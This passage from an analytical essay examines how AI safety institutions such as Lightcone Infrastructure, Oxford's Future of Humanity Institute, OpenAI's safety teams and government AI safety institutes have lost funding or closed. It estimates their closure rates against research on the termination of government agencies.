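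Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helped start the Cambridge centre, and an associated funder provided $1.7 million towards the settlement. Part of this was an advance on Tallinn's future donations, so he would give Lightcone only half of what his advisers recommended until he had withheld $1.29 million. Lightcone survived the lawsuit, but it had to use income meant for new work to pay for work it had already done.

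The collapse also made Habryka less willing to support the community that Lightcone served. Lightcone closed its shared offices in March 2023, though no funder or court forced him to make that decision. In a statement in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, he explained that he had already doubted whether the AI safety and effective altruism communities were on track to solve important problems, and that FTX had greatly increased his doubts.

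### How much of the gap others filled

Other donors replaced only part of the money. Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million. In 2023 the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave it $1 million each, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone also ran Lightspeed Grants, which distributed about $8 million to other projects, according to Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*.

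The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives much of his money, continued to make grants. It chooses them using the S-Process, which Lightcone Infrastructure helped build. Several independent advisers assess each applicant, and software combines their judgements. Lightcone reported that donors had distributed over $100 million through the system in five years, or about $20 million a year. The Future Fund had planned to give away at least five times that annual amount in its first year.

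Open Philanthropy's lawyers also helped by preparing guidance for charities caught up in the bankruptcy. But the foundation was already the largest donor to many of these groups, and the end of the Future Fund left them more dependent on it.

### Coefficient Giving and its donors

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, investigates charities and recommends grants. Much of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The donors can decline a recommendation, so a charity can persuade the staff who assess it and still get nothing.

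There is no agreed figure for Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding, and any estimate depends heavily on which spending it includes. Its share of all spending on AI safety is much smaller than its share of donations to independent charities, because AI companies and governments also pay for safety work. Donations are also hard to add up, because some donors don't publish them and many grants cover several years or subjects.

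Lightcone Infrastructure puts the foundation's support for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, at around $100 million, about as much as the lower estimate of the Future Fund's total giving. The foundation is also one of the main donors to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Lightcone had three main funders in 2022: the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy began to withdraw in 2023. It recommended grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023).

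By late 2024 Good Ventures had stopped accepting any recommendations to fund Lightcone Infrastructure. The foundation could no longer use Good Ventures' money for projects that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work. The term refers to support for the network of people around LessWrong, who try to reason more accurately and were among the first to worry about advanced AI. Lightcone describes the limits as confusing and still under discussion, and attributes the decision to concern about Moskovitz's reputation. Lightcone lost its funding, however, and the donors may describe their reasons differently.

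The foundation's own research had been favourable to Lightcone. In 2020 it asked people who were doing good work in its priority areas what had helped them get there, and weighted their answers by how much it thought their work would achieve. LessWrong cost $46 for each point of estimated impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Of the programmes that Lightcone lists from the survey, only SPARC, which was largely run by volunteers, cost less per point. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at the foundation who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, wrote that he thought LessWrong had been strongly positive and would probably remain so.

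These estimates are rough, and Lightcone published them while asking for money, but they suggest that the foundation's staff still thought the work was good. A charity in this position can't win the money back by doing better research or cutting costs, because the donors object to being associated with it.

### Lightcone's search for smaller donors

With two of its three main funders gone and half of Tallinn's recommended grants going towards the settlement, Lightcone estimated that it had lost five-sixths of its former funding. It also owed $1 million a year in mortgage interest on its campus, Lighthaven, a hotel it had bought for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million converting. FTX never paid for the campus directly, but it had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively.

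In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million. It had to postpone that year's interest payment from November to March. It offered donors T-shirts, engraved benches and, for larger gifts, naming rights to a room or garden. One reader suggested halving its six staff members' salaries, which averaged about $230,000, and charging regular customers of the campus more.

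Donations in the year after the appeal almost exactly covered the $3.1 million that Lightcone spent in 2025 beyond what it earned, including $1 million in postponed interest. Lighthaven nearly covered its own costs, with $3.2 million in revenue and $3.6 million in expenses. This revenue gave Lightcone an income that no donor controlled, although a bad year for conferences could make the campus a financial burden again.

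A year later, Lightcone Infrastructure had less than a month of runway and needed another $2 million to carry on as before. It warned that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) records donations of $1,457,155, just above that minimum.

Lightcone now depends less on any one person's opinion than it did in 2022, because no single small donor can end its work by leaving. But small donors rarely commit for more than a year, so Lightcone has to persuade them again each winter.

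### Money from AI company staff

The largest new source of donations may be employees of AI companies. In late 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure estimated a roughly 35% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026. Anthropic had promised to match some early employees' charitable donations three to one. If the company went public, Habryka wrote, he would not be surprised to see its staff trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $20 billion a year by the end of 2027.

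The sale went ahead on 19 November 2026, according to WPXI's report on Anthropic's delayed model. That alone doesn't show whether Habryka's forecast for donations was right, and much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety.

If even a small part of this money reached AI safety charities, they would depend much less on Moskovitz and Tuna. But their funding would still be concentrated, because hundreds of donors would all owe their wealth to Anthropic. A fall in the company's share price could reduce all their giving at once, much as the failure of FTX ruined all four of the Future Fund's main donors. Charities that criticise Anthropic or test its models would also be taking money from people who profit from its success. Habryka thought Lightcone's fairly adversarial attitude to the AI companies made it a poor fit to distribute all of this money, though he still planned to help build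 a system for doing so.

### How much warning a funder gives

The table compares four ways in which a funder has stopped supporting an organisation.

| Reason | Example | Warning | Money already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | FTX Future Fund, 2022 | One day between the team's resignation and the filing | Exposed to clawback |
| Change of mind | Elon Musk and OpenAI, 2018 | A dispute over control, but no agreed notice period | Kept, although Musk later sued |
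| Reputational caution | Good Ventures and Lightcone, 2024 | Until existing grants ran out | Kept |
| Shift of strategy | Open Philanthropy and part of Lightcone's work, 2023 | An exit grant of $370,000 | Kept |

The last entry involves some guesswork, because Open Philanthropy did not explain in its grant notice why it was ending that support. The exit grant of $370,000 was also modest. Lightcone was then spending an average of about $2.3 million a year, so the grant would have paid for less than two months of all Lightcone's work, though it only had to cover part of that work.

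A planned withdrawal is usually the easiest to survive. The funder has no quarrel with the charity and can recommend it to other donors, and a final grant gives the charity time to approach them. A funder that leaves to protect its reputation can give as much time, but the charity may find it harder to attract new donors, who may ask why the first one left. Bankruptcy is by far the worst of the four. It gives almost no warning, and it may leave several charities competing for the same replacement donors while also paying lawyers.

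### A worked example of runway

Suppose a charity spends $2 million a year, receives the same amount in donations and has $1 million in reserve. One funder provides 70% of its income and stops giving. The charity still receives $600,000 a year from others, so it is now short by $1.4 million a year. Its runway is the reserve divided by this annual shortfall:

$1 million ÷ $1.4 million = 0.71 years, or a little under nine months.

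That assumes the charity does not cut its spending. To last 18 months, it would have to cut spending immediately by about 37%, to $1.27 million a year. If it waited four months, hoping to find another donor, it would use up $467,000 of its reserve and then have to cut spending by about 47% to reach the same date.

Now suppose the funder has gone bankrupt and the estate demands the return of last year's $1.4 million. The charity can't pay in full because the claim is larger than its reserve. If it settled on Lightcone's terms, it would return half, or $700,000, and spend another 15%, or $210,000, on lawyers. That would leave $90,000, enough for about three weeks at its current rate of spending.

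A settlement may take a year or more, and the charity could spread the payments or find a donor to help, as Lightcone did. But it can't safely spend the disputed money in the meantime. If its board sets aside $500,000 for a possible settlement before any court has decided whether the charity owes anything, its runway falls from nearly nine months to just over four.

Some charities keep larger reserves. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) aims to hold enough for 12 months. Forethought, a research non-profit, has enough money to continue its existing work until mid-December 2026 (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025). A year's reserve is useful protection if a funder changes strategy, but a clawback demand could still exhaust it. Holding much more has a drawback, because donors who think AI risks are urgent want charities to spend their money soon.

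### Founders

Charities can also depend on one person inside the organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley is one of the oldest AI safety groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, but others have since run it, including Luke Muehlhauser, Nate Soares and, more recently, Malo Bourgon. Unlike Bostrom at Oxford, Yudkowsky could concentrate on ideas while others managed the staff and accounts.

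MIRI has changed its work as well as its managers. In 2018 its researchers were publishing theoretical work on how an AI system could reason about a world that it is part of. By 2024 MIRI was moving from research to advocacy. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling warning about AI far more capable than people.

MIRI's history is good evidence that a charity can survive a change of chief executive, but weaker evidence that it can survive the loss of its founder, because Yudkowsky never left. People who valued MIRI's earlier research lost much of it when MIRI turned to advocacy, though no host or funder is known to have forced the change. In 2024 Habryka wrote that, with the Future of Humanity Institute closed and MIRI focusing on advocacy, researchers no longer had anywhere to do broad work on humanity's future together.

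Lightcone depends more directly on the person who runs it. Habryka led both its legal defence and its fundraising, and one critic has advised against donating because of how he handles conflicts. The $1.4 million minimum was also partly his personal decision. Other people might have tried to run LessWrong for less, but he did not expect to be willing to run it for long on a much smaller budget. If Lightcone closed, he planned to sell the campus and find somewhere for LessWrong's contents to go.

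## Which hosts have lasted, and how the failures compare

A faculty, a company, a government and a donor each control different things that a safety institution needs, so the institutions that depend on them fail in different ways. The table compares six of the main cases.

| Case | What the institution lost | Who decided | Warning | Could anyone undo it? | Staff and work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
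| University: Future of Humanity Institute | Permission to hire and raise money, then its contracts | Faculty of Philosophy | More than three years | Yes, until most staff had left | Staff dispersed; the governance team, which left early, grew |
| Company: OpenAI's Superalignment | Chips, then its existence as a team | Senior managers | Months of refused requests, then days | On paper at any time | Reassigned within OpenAI, though many safety staff soon left |
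| Company: Microsoft's ethics and society team | Most of its members, then the rest | Senior managers | About five months | On paper at any time | Last members laid off; a rule-writing office remained |
| Government: US AI Safety Institute | Part of its mandate, and its name | Commerce secretary | About four months | Yes, by another announcement | Testing continued; publication later stopped |
| Funder: FTX Future Fund | Promised grants, and some money already paid | Nobody, because the donors' company failed | One day | No | Grantees cut spending, settled with the estate or found other donors |
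| Funder: Good Ventures and Lightcone | Future grants | The foundation's donors | Until existing grants ran out | Only if the donors changed their minds | Lightcone survived on smaller donations |

Most of these institutions were losing people or resources before anyone announced a decision. The Future Fund's grantees were the exception, because their money disappeared almost overnight.

None of the hosts or funders is known to have examined the research and found it poor. OpenAI's leaders came closest when they said they wanted more testing of current models. Oxford gave no specific reason, and Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone even though the staff who advised it thought well of LessWrong. Better research would probably have given these institutions only limited protection.

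A warning is most useful to an institution that can act without its host's permission. The Future of Humanity Institute had the longest warning of the six and still closed, because the freeze that served as its warning also stopped it from hiring or raising money. Lightcone had less time, but it was free to ask anyone for donations.

The hosts could have reversed all these decisions except the bankruptcy. Oxford could have lifted its freeze, and OpenAI could still announce a new Superalignment team. But the staff who left would be hard to get back. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who left OpenAI in the months around the resignations of Superalignment's two leaders.

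Governments can also change who controls an institution without announcing it, so its place on an organisation chart can be a poor guide to who runs it. CNA reports, citing a Commerce Department official, that in about April 2026 Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the US testing centre. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) still described the centre as "an independent division of the Commerce Department".

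### Counting the endings

A closure rate is the number of institutions that ended divided by the total institution-years, where one institution-year is one institution existing for one year. The table below covers institutions with reasonably clear dates, up to the end of November 2026, and rounds the older ones to whole years.

| Institution | Host | Start | End | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
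| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 2005 | April 2024 | 19 | Closure |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford | 2018 | July 2025 | 7 | Closure |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | 2012 | Still running | 14 | Survival |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley | August 2016 | Presumed still running | 10 | Survival |
| Superalignment | OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | 0.9 | Absorption |
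| AGI Readiness | OpenAI | Unclear | October 2024 | 1 (assumed) | Absorption |
| Mission Alignment | OpenAI | September 2024 | Early 2026 | 1.4 | Absorption |
| Preparedness | OpenAI | October 2023 | July 2026, disputed | 2.8 or 3.1 | Disputed |
| Alignment teams, counted as one | Anthropic | 2021 | Still running | 5 | Survival |
| US AI Safety Institute and successors | Commerce Department | November 2023 | Still running | 3.1 | Repurposing |
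| UK AI Security Institute | Technology ministry, then Cabinet Office | November 2023 | Still running | 3.1 | Repurposing |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | January 2024 | Still running | 2.9 | Survival |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | None | 2000 | Still running | 26 | Survival |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | None, after an initial sponsor | 2021 | Still running | 5 | Survival |
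| Lightcone Infrastructure | None | 2022 or earlier | Still running | 4 | Survival |

The four university centres existed for 19 + 7 + 14 + 10 = 50 years between them, and two of them closed:

2 closures ÷ 50 institution-years = 0.04, or 4% a year.

At that rate, a centre would have about a one-in-three chance of closing within ten years.

Two closures are so few that chance could easily have made the number higher or lower. The usual way to allow for this is to treat closures as a Poisson process, meaning random events that occur at a steady average rate. The lowest plausible average is 0.24 closures in 50 years, at which two or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The highest is 7.2, at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 50 gives a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 14% a year, so the chance of closing within ten years could be as low as 5% or as high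 as about 75%.

The Berkeley figure assumes that the centre has kept operating since its 2023 progress report. Ending Berkeley's count in 2023 would raise the rate only to 4.3%. Cambridge's other AI centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, has existed since 2016 but has a broader purpose than safety. Including it would lower the rate to 3.3%. Either choice would change the rate much less than one more closure would.

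The next table gives the same calculation for the other hosts. It counts both closures and absorptions as endings.

| Group | Endings | Institution-years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centres | 2 | 50 | 4% | 0.5% to 14% |
| Company teams, if Preparedness ended | 4 | 11.1 | 36% | 10% to 92% |
| Company teams, if Preparedness survived | 3 | 11.4 | 26% | 5% to 77% |
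| Government bodies | 0 | 9.1 | 0% | 0% to 41% |
| Charities | 0 | 35 | 0% | 0% to 11% |

### Company teams

Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) dates the Preparedness team to October 2023, when it covered persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that could copy or adapt themselves. AGI Readiness has no clear start date. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that its leader's departure became public on 23 October 2024, and one year is only a guess at how long the team had existed by then. If it had existed for three years, the company rate would be 22% or 31%, depending on how Preparedness is counted.

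Whichever side is right in the dispute over Preparedness, company teams ended several times as fast as university centres, though the intervals overlap slightly.

Every ending in the company count happened at OpenAI, where the rate was 47% or 66% a year, so a typical team lasted about two years or less. Anthropic's record is five years without an ending. An average of the two describes neither company well, and it would fall if it included DeepMind's AGI safety group, whose start date is unclear. If that group has existed for eight years, the combined rate would be between 15% and 21%.

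The rate excludes the ethics teams at Microsoft and Meta because most have no clear start date and they worked on a different subject. Including Meta's Responsible AI team, which lasted from 2019 to late 2023, would lower the rate slightly whether or not Preparedness ended.

The table counts absorption as an ending. If it counted only closures, the companies would have a misleading rate of zero and the universities would look worse.

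### Government bodies and charities

No government body in the table has closed, but their lifetimes so far add up to only nine years. Even if their true closure rate were 10% a year, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing no closures in that time. We can say only that their closure rate is probably lower than that of OpenAI's teams.

The government rate of zero also excludes two changes made in 2025, when ministers narrowed the British institute's remit and the American institute lost part of its mandate. If both count as endings, the rate rises to 22% a year. If every change of name counts as an ending, the American institute has ended twice and the British institute once, and the rate is 33%, close to the figure for company teams.

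The charities have the best record on paper, with no endings in 35 combined years. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accounts for 26 of those years, and Lightcone came within a month of running out of money. Adding the Future Fund, a funder whose interests included AI, would give one ending in just under 36 years, or about 3% a year.

### Problems with the count

The intervals in the table are too narrow because they assume independent events, and the endings within each group are not independent. Both university closures happened in the same Oxford faculty, and the same managers could reorganise all of OpenAI's teams. Without the Oxford faculty, the university record is 24 years and no closures. Attributing every ending in the table to one faculty and one company would be almost as accurate as attributing them to types of host.

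People became interested in the fragility of safety institutions largely because the Future of Humanity Institute and Superalignment failed, so any list that starts from these cases is also biased toward failure. Without the Future of Humanity Institute, there is one closure in 31 years, or about 3% a year. University centres that survive quietly are easy to overlook, and adding five that had each lasted a decade would halve the original 4%.

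For charities, by contrast, the failure rate is probably too low. A small group that runs out of money may close without any news coverage, while surviving charities keep publishing annual reports and appeals. Counting three forgotten charities that lasted three years each would raise the charity failure rate from zero to nearly 7%.

The government bodies are also hard to judge because they are all about three years old, which is how long Oxford originally expected the Future of Humanity Institute to last. We can't yet tell how they will fare when their founders have moved on or a second unfriendly government arrives.

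Finally, a team is much smaller than an organisation. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven employees, and moving them took little more than a management decision, whereas closing a university institute means ending leases, grants and contracts. Because companies routinely reorganise teams, they would have a higher failure rate than universities even if they valued safety just as much.

### How often other organisations end

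In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Kaufman (1976) found that 15% of the American federal agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973, a rate of only about 0.3% a year. But he compared only those two years, so his data omit any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. He also looked only at agencies within executive departments, which may last longer than others.

Lewis (2002) avoided the snapshot problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* by following 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so they ended at a rate of about 3.8% a year, more than ten times the rate that Kaufman's figures imply.

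*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) covers 63 bodies that the US government created in the first years of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. By 2007, 47 of them had ended. The 63 bodies had existed for a combined 1,854 years, so the rate was about 2.5% a year. The risk was much higher early on, when 19 ended within five years, or about 7% a year. Twenty lasted at least half a century.

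Companies do not last especially long either. Publicly traded North American companies have a half-life of about a decade, which is also a loss of about 7% a year.

These rates depend on what researchers count as an ending. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviews twelve articles and finds two approaches. Researchers interested in political control tend to count mergers, reorganisations and sometimes new names, because each is a political decision about the organisation. Those interested in how institutions adapt count only complete disappearances. In two of the samples reviewed, 58% and 71% of organisations ended within 23 years, but one of those figures includes name changes.

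Lewis took a middle position, counting an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. By this rule, the American centre survived 2025 because it stayed in the Commerce Department, and the British institute survived its 2026 move to the Cabinet Office because it moved whole. But if the White House took over the American centre completely and gave it new duties under its latest name, the centre could count as terminated even if every employee kept their job.

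Kuipers and colleagues suggest dropping the language of life and death and studying "transitions" instead. That would suit safety institutions, since many have changed without disappearing. But there are far too few cases to estimate a rate for each kind of transition.

### Whether safety institutions are unusually fragile

At Lewis's average rate, 50 institution-years would produce about 1.9 endings, and the university centres had two. The match is partly luck, but the count gives no reason to think that a university safety centre is more likely to close than an ordinary federal agency. If anything, the centres did slightly better than expected for young organisations, since about half of the agencies in both American studies were gone within 12 years.

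Other university centres or charities would make a better comparison than agencies, because their hosts and funders are more like those of the safety institutions. But Lewis left educational and research bodies out of his data, and Kuipers and colleagues excluded non-profits and foundations from their review, so the agency rates are only a rough substitute. Ordinary research centres may well close more often than agencies, which don't usually depend on three-year research grants. If so, the safety centres would look even more durable by comparison.

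The company teams look fragile, even compared with young agencies. At a rate of 7% a year, 11.4 years would produce about 0.8 endings, and the chance of three or more would be only about one in twenty. But the right comparison is with ordinary teams at fast-growing technology companies, which may be just as short-lived. According to TNW, OpenAI also shut down its Sora video app, and the head of Preparedness changed jobs after only about five months in the post. The figures therefore show that a team at OpenAI is a poor place for work that must last ten years, but they don't show that OpenAI dissolves safety teams faster than other teams.

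If each government body had a 7% chance of closing each year, there would be about an even chance that none would have closed by now, so their survival is unsurprising.

The American centre may deserve more credit than the British and European bodies, because it faced several of the dangers Lewis identified. He estimated that an agency's risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the one in office at its creation. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

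In January 2025 the American institute had an unfriendly president, a unified government and no statute establishing it. Multiplying the three effects gives about seven times the risk of an agency with none of these disadvantages. If that agency had a 2% chance of ending each year, the institute's chance would have been about 13%. The institute would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of surviving two years, so its survival was more likely than the press predicted in early 2025.

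One of these dangers is about to recede, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By Lewis's estimate, divided government should roughly halve the centre's risk from January, but the true benefit is probably smaller. Lewis's explanation is that an agency's defenders in one branch can block its opponents in the other, whereas the commerce secretary can close the centre without a vote in Congress because it has no statute. The bill to give it one will lapse in January unless both houses pass it first.

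The New Deal bodies seem to support Lewis's finding on executive action. The eight created by order of Roosevelt or a department lasted 8.5 years on average, while the other 55 lasted 31.3. But Boin and colleagues also list eight emergency relief bodies that lasted 8.1 years on average. If these are largely the same organisations, many may have closed because the emergency ended, and the lack of a founding law may have mattered little.

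Sympathetic governments also close institutions. Of the New Deal bodies that have ended, 83% did so while Democrats, who had created them, controlled both the presidency and Congress. The British institute has so far had only sympathetic governments, and the New Deal record suggests that sympathy alone may not keep it open.

### When an ending is a success

In all these rates, an ending counts as a bad outcome, but some institutions ought to end. In a personal reflection on the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg wrote that 19 years was not bad for a three-year project. He passed on a friend's suggestion that perhaps every organisation should close after 20 years and restart only if it is still useful, without the habits and procedures it had accumulated. Sandberg worries that organisations can forget their mission and keep using money and talented people that others could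 use better.

The institute's influence outlasted it. One commenter on Sandberg's report credited it with developing terms such as "information hazard" (true information that could cause harm if it spread) and with starting AI governance as a serious field of research. By the end of 2025, the governance centre that had spun out of it employed about as many people as the institute had at its peak. Carrick Flynn, who blamed Oxford for killing the institute, thought that dozens of organisations were carrying on its mission and that the mission was now safe.

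A count of institutions records the end of a team but misses what its former members go on to do. People, like ideas, can move to other institutions. Collin Burns, whom Fortune listed among the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, appears to be the same Collin Burns who later worked at Anthropic and briefly directed the American testing centre in 2026.

Several smaller organisations may also be safer than one large one. Sandberg hoped for more institutes that did not all think alike, partly so they would criticise each other and partly so the field could survive losing any one of them. He thought his own institute had developed a shared worldview that may have needed more challenge. Dispersing its members could have helped with that.

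Sandberg still believed that the institute had closed too early. He argued that the field also needs closely connected organisations, because people have to work together to develop substantial ideas. One member told him that the institute's success had depended on a few rare people and a particular intellectual culture, which a manager could not recreate by copying its structure. If that is right, restarting a closed institute would be difficult, because its former members might have taken jobs with different employers and could no longer easily discuss ideas in person.

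Under a 20-year limit, someone would also have to decide whether the work was still useful. At Oxford, that would most likely have been the faculty that froze the institute's hiring. A fixed review date would have given staff time to prepare, but it would also have made it easier for an unfriendly host to justify refusing to renew the institute.

Governments have some experience with such limits. Eleven of the New Deal bodies that Boin and colleagues studied had a sunset clause, which ends an organisation on a set date unless someone renews it. They lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 for the rest. Bodies with a planned ending date were evidently not very short-lived, though we can't tell from the average how often anyone seriously asked whether to renew them.

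The institute closed near the time Sandberg's friend had proposed, since it would have turned 20 in 2025. But the friend had in mind a deliberate ending, with the chance of a fresh start. The institute closed after three years when it could not recruit, and some staff learned of the decision only weeks beforehand. It had no chance to choose a successor or hand over unfinished projects while still at full strength.

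### What dispersal loses

In 1994 Republicans in Congress proposed abolishing three science agencies in the Interior Department. The following year they closed the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. They ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency but moved most of its staff and work to the US Geological Survey. The Geological Survey, the third agency on the list, carried on as before. Lewis counts both the Bureau of Mines and the Biological Service as terminated, but far more of the Biological Service's work survived.

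Moving an institution's work can change what it achieves, even when the work survives. Lewis argues that an agency's place in government affects how much influence politicians have over it, and so affects policy. One of his examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had annoyed some members of Congress with unwelcome predictions of cotton prices. Southern conservatives also disliked its survey of a community in Mississippi. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its functions between two other services, though the government still had agricultural economists.

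An AI company that divides its risk assessors among other teams, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2026, could lose something similar. Each assessor may still do good work, but somebody has to tell the managers if the overall danger is unacceptable.

TNW proposed judging OpenAI's new arrangement by whether the company announced its next pause itself or someone else discovered it. The results so far are mixed. OpenAI disclosed that it was stopping training in September 2026, but the public learned from a newspaper that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases someone inside the company could still order a halt.

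The harm done when an institution's staff disperse therefore depends on its purpose. A research institute produces papers, ideas and trained people, all of which can outlast it, so the closure at Oxford destroyed less than it seemed to at the time. An institution that tests models before release is useful mainly while it exists. Its old reports don't cover new models, and its former staff can't delay a new model unless their new employer gives them the access and authority to do so.
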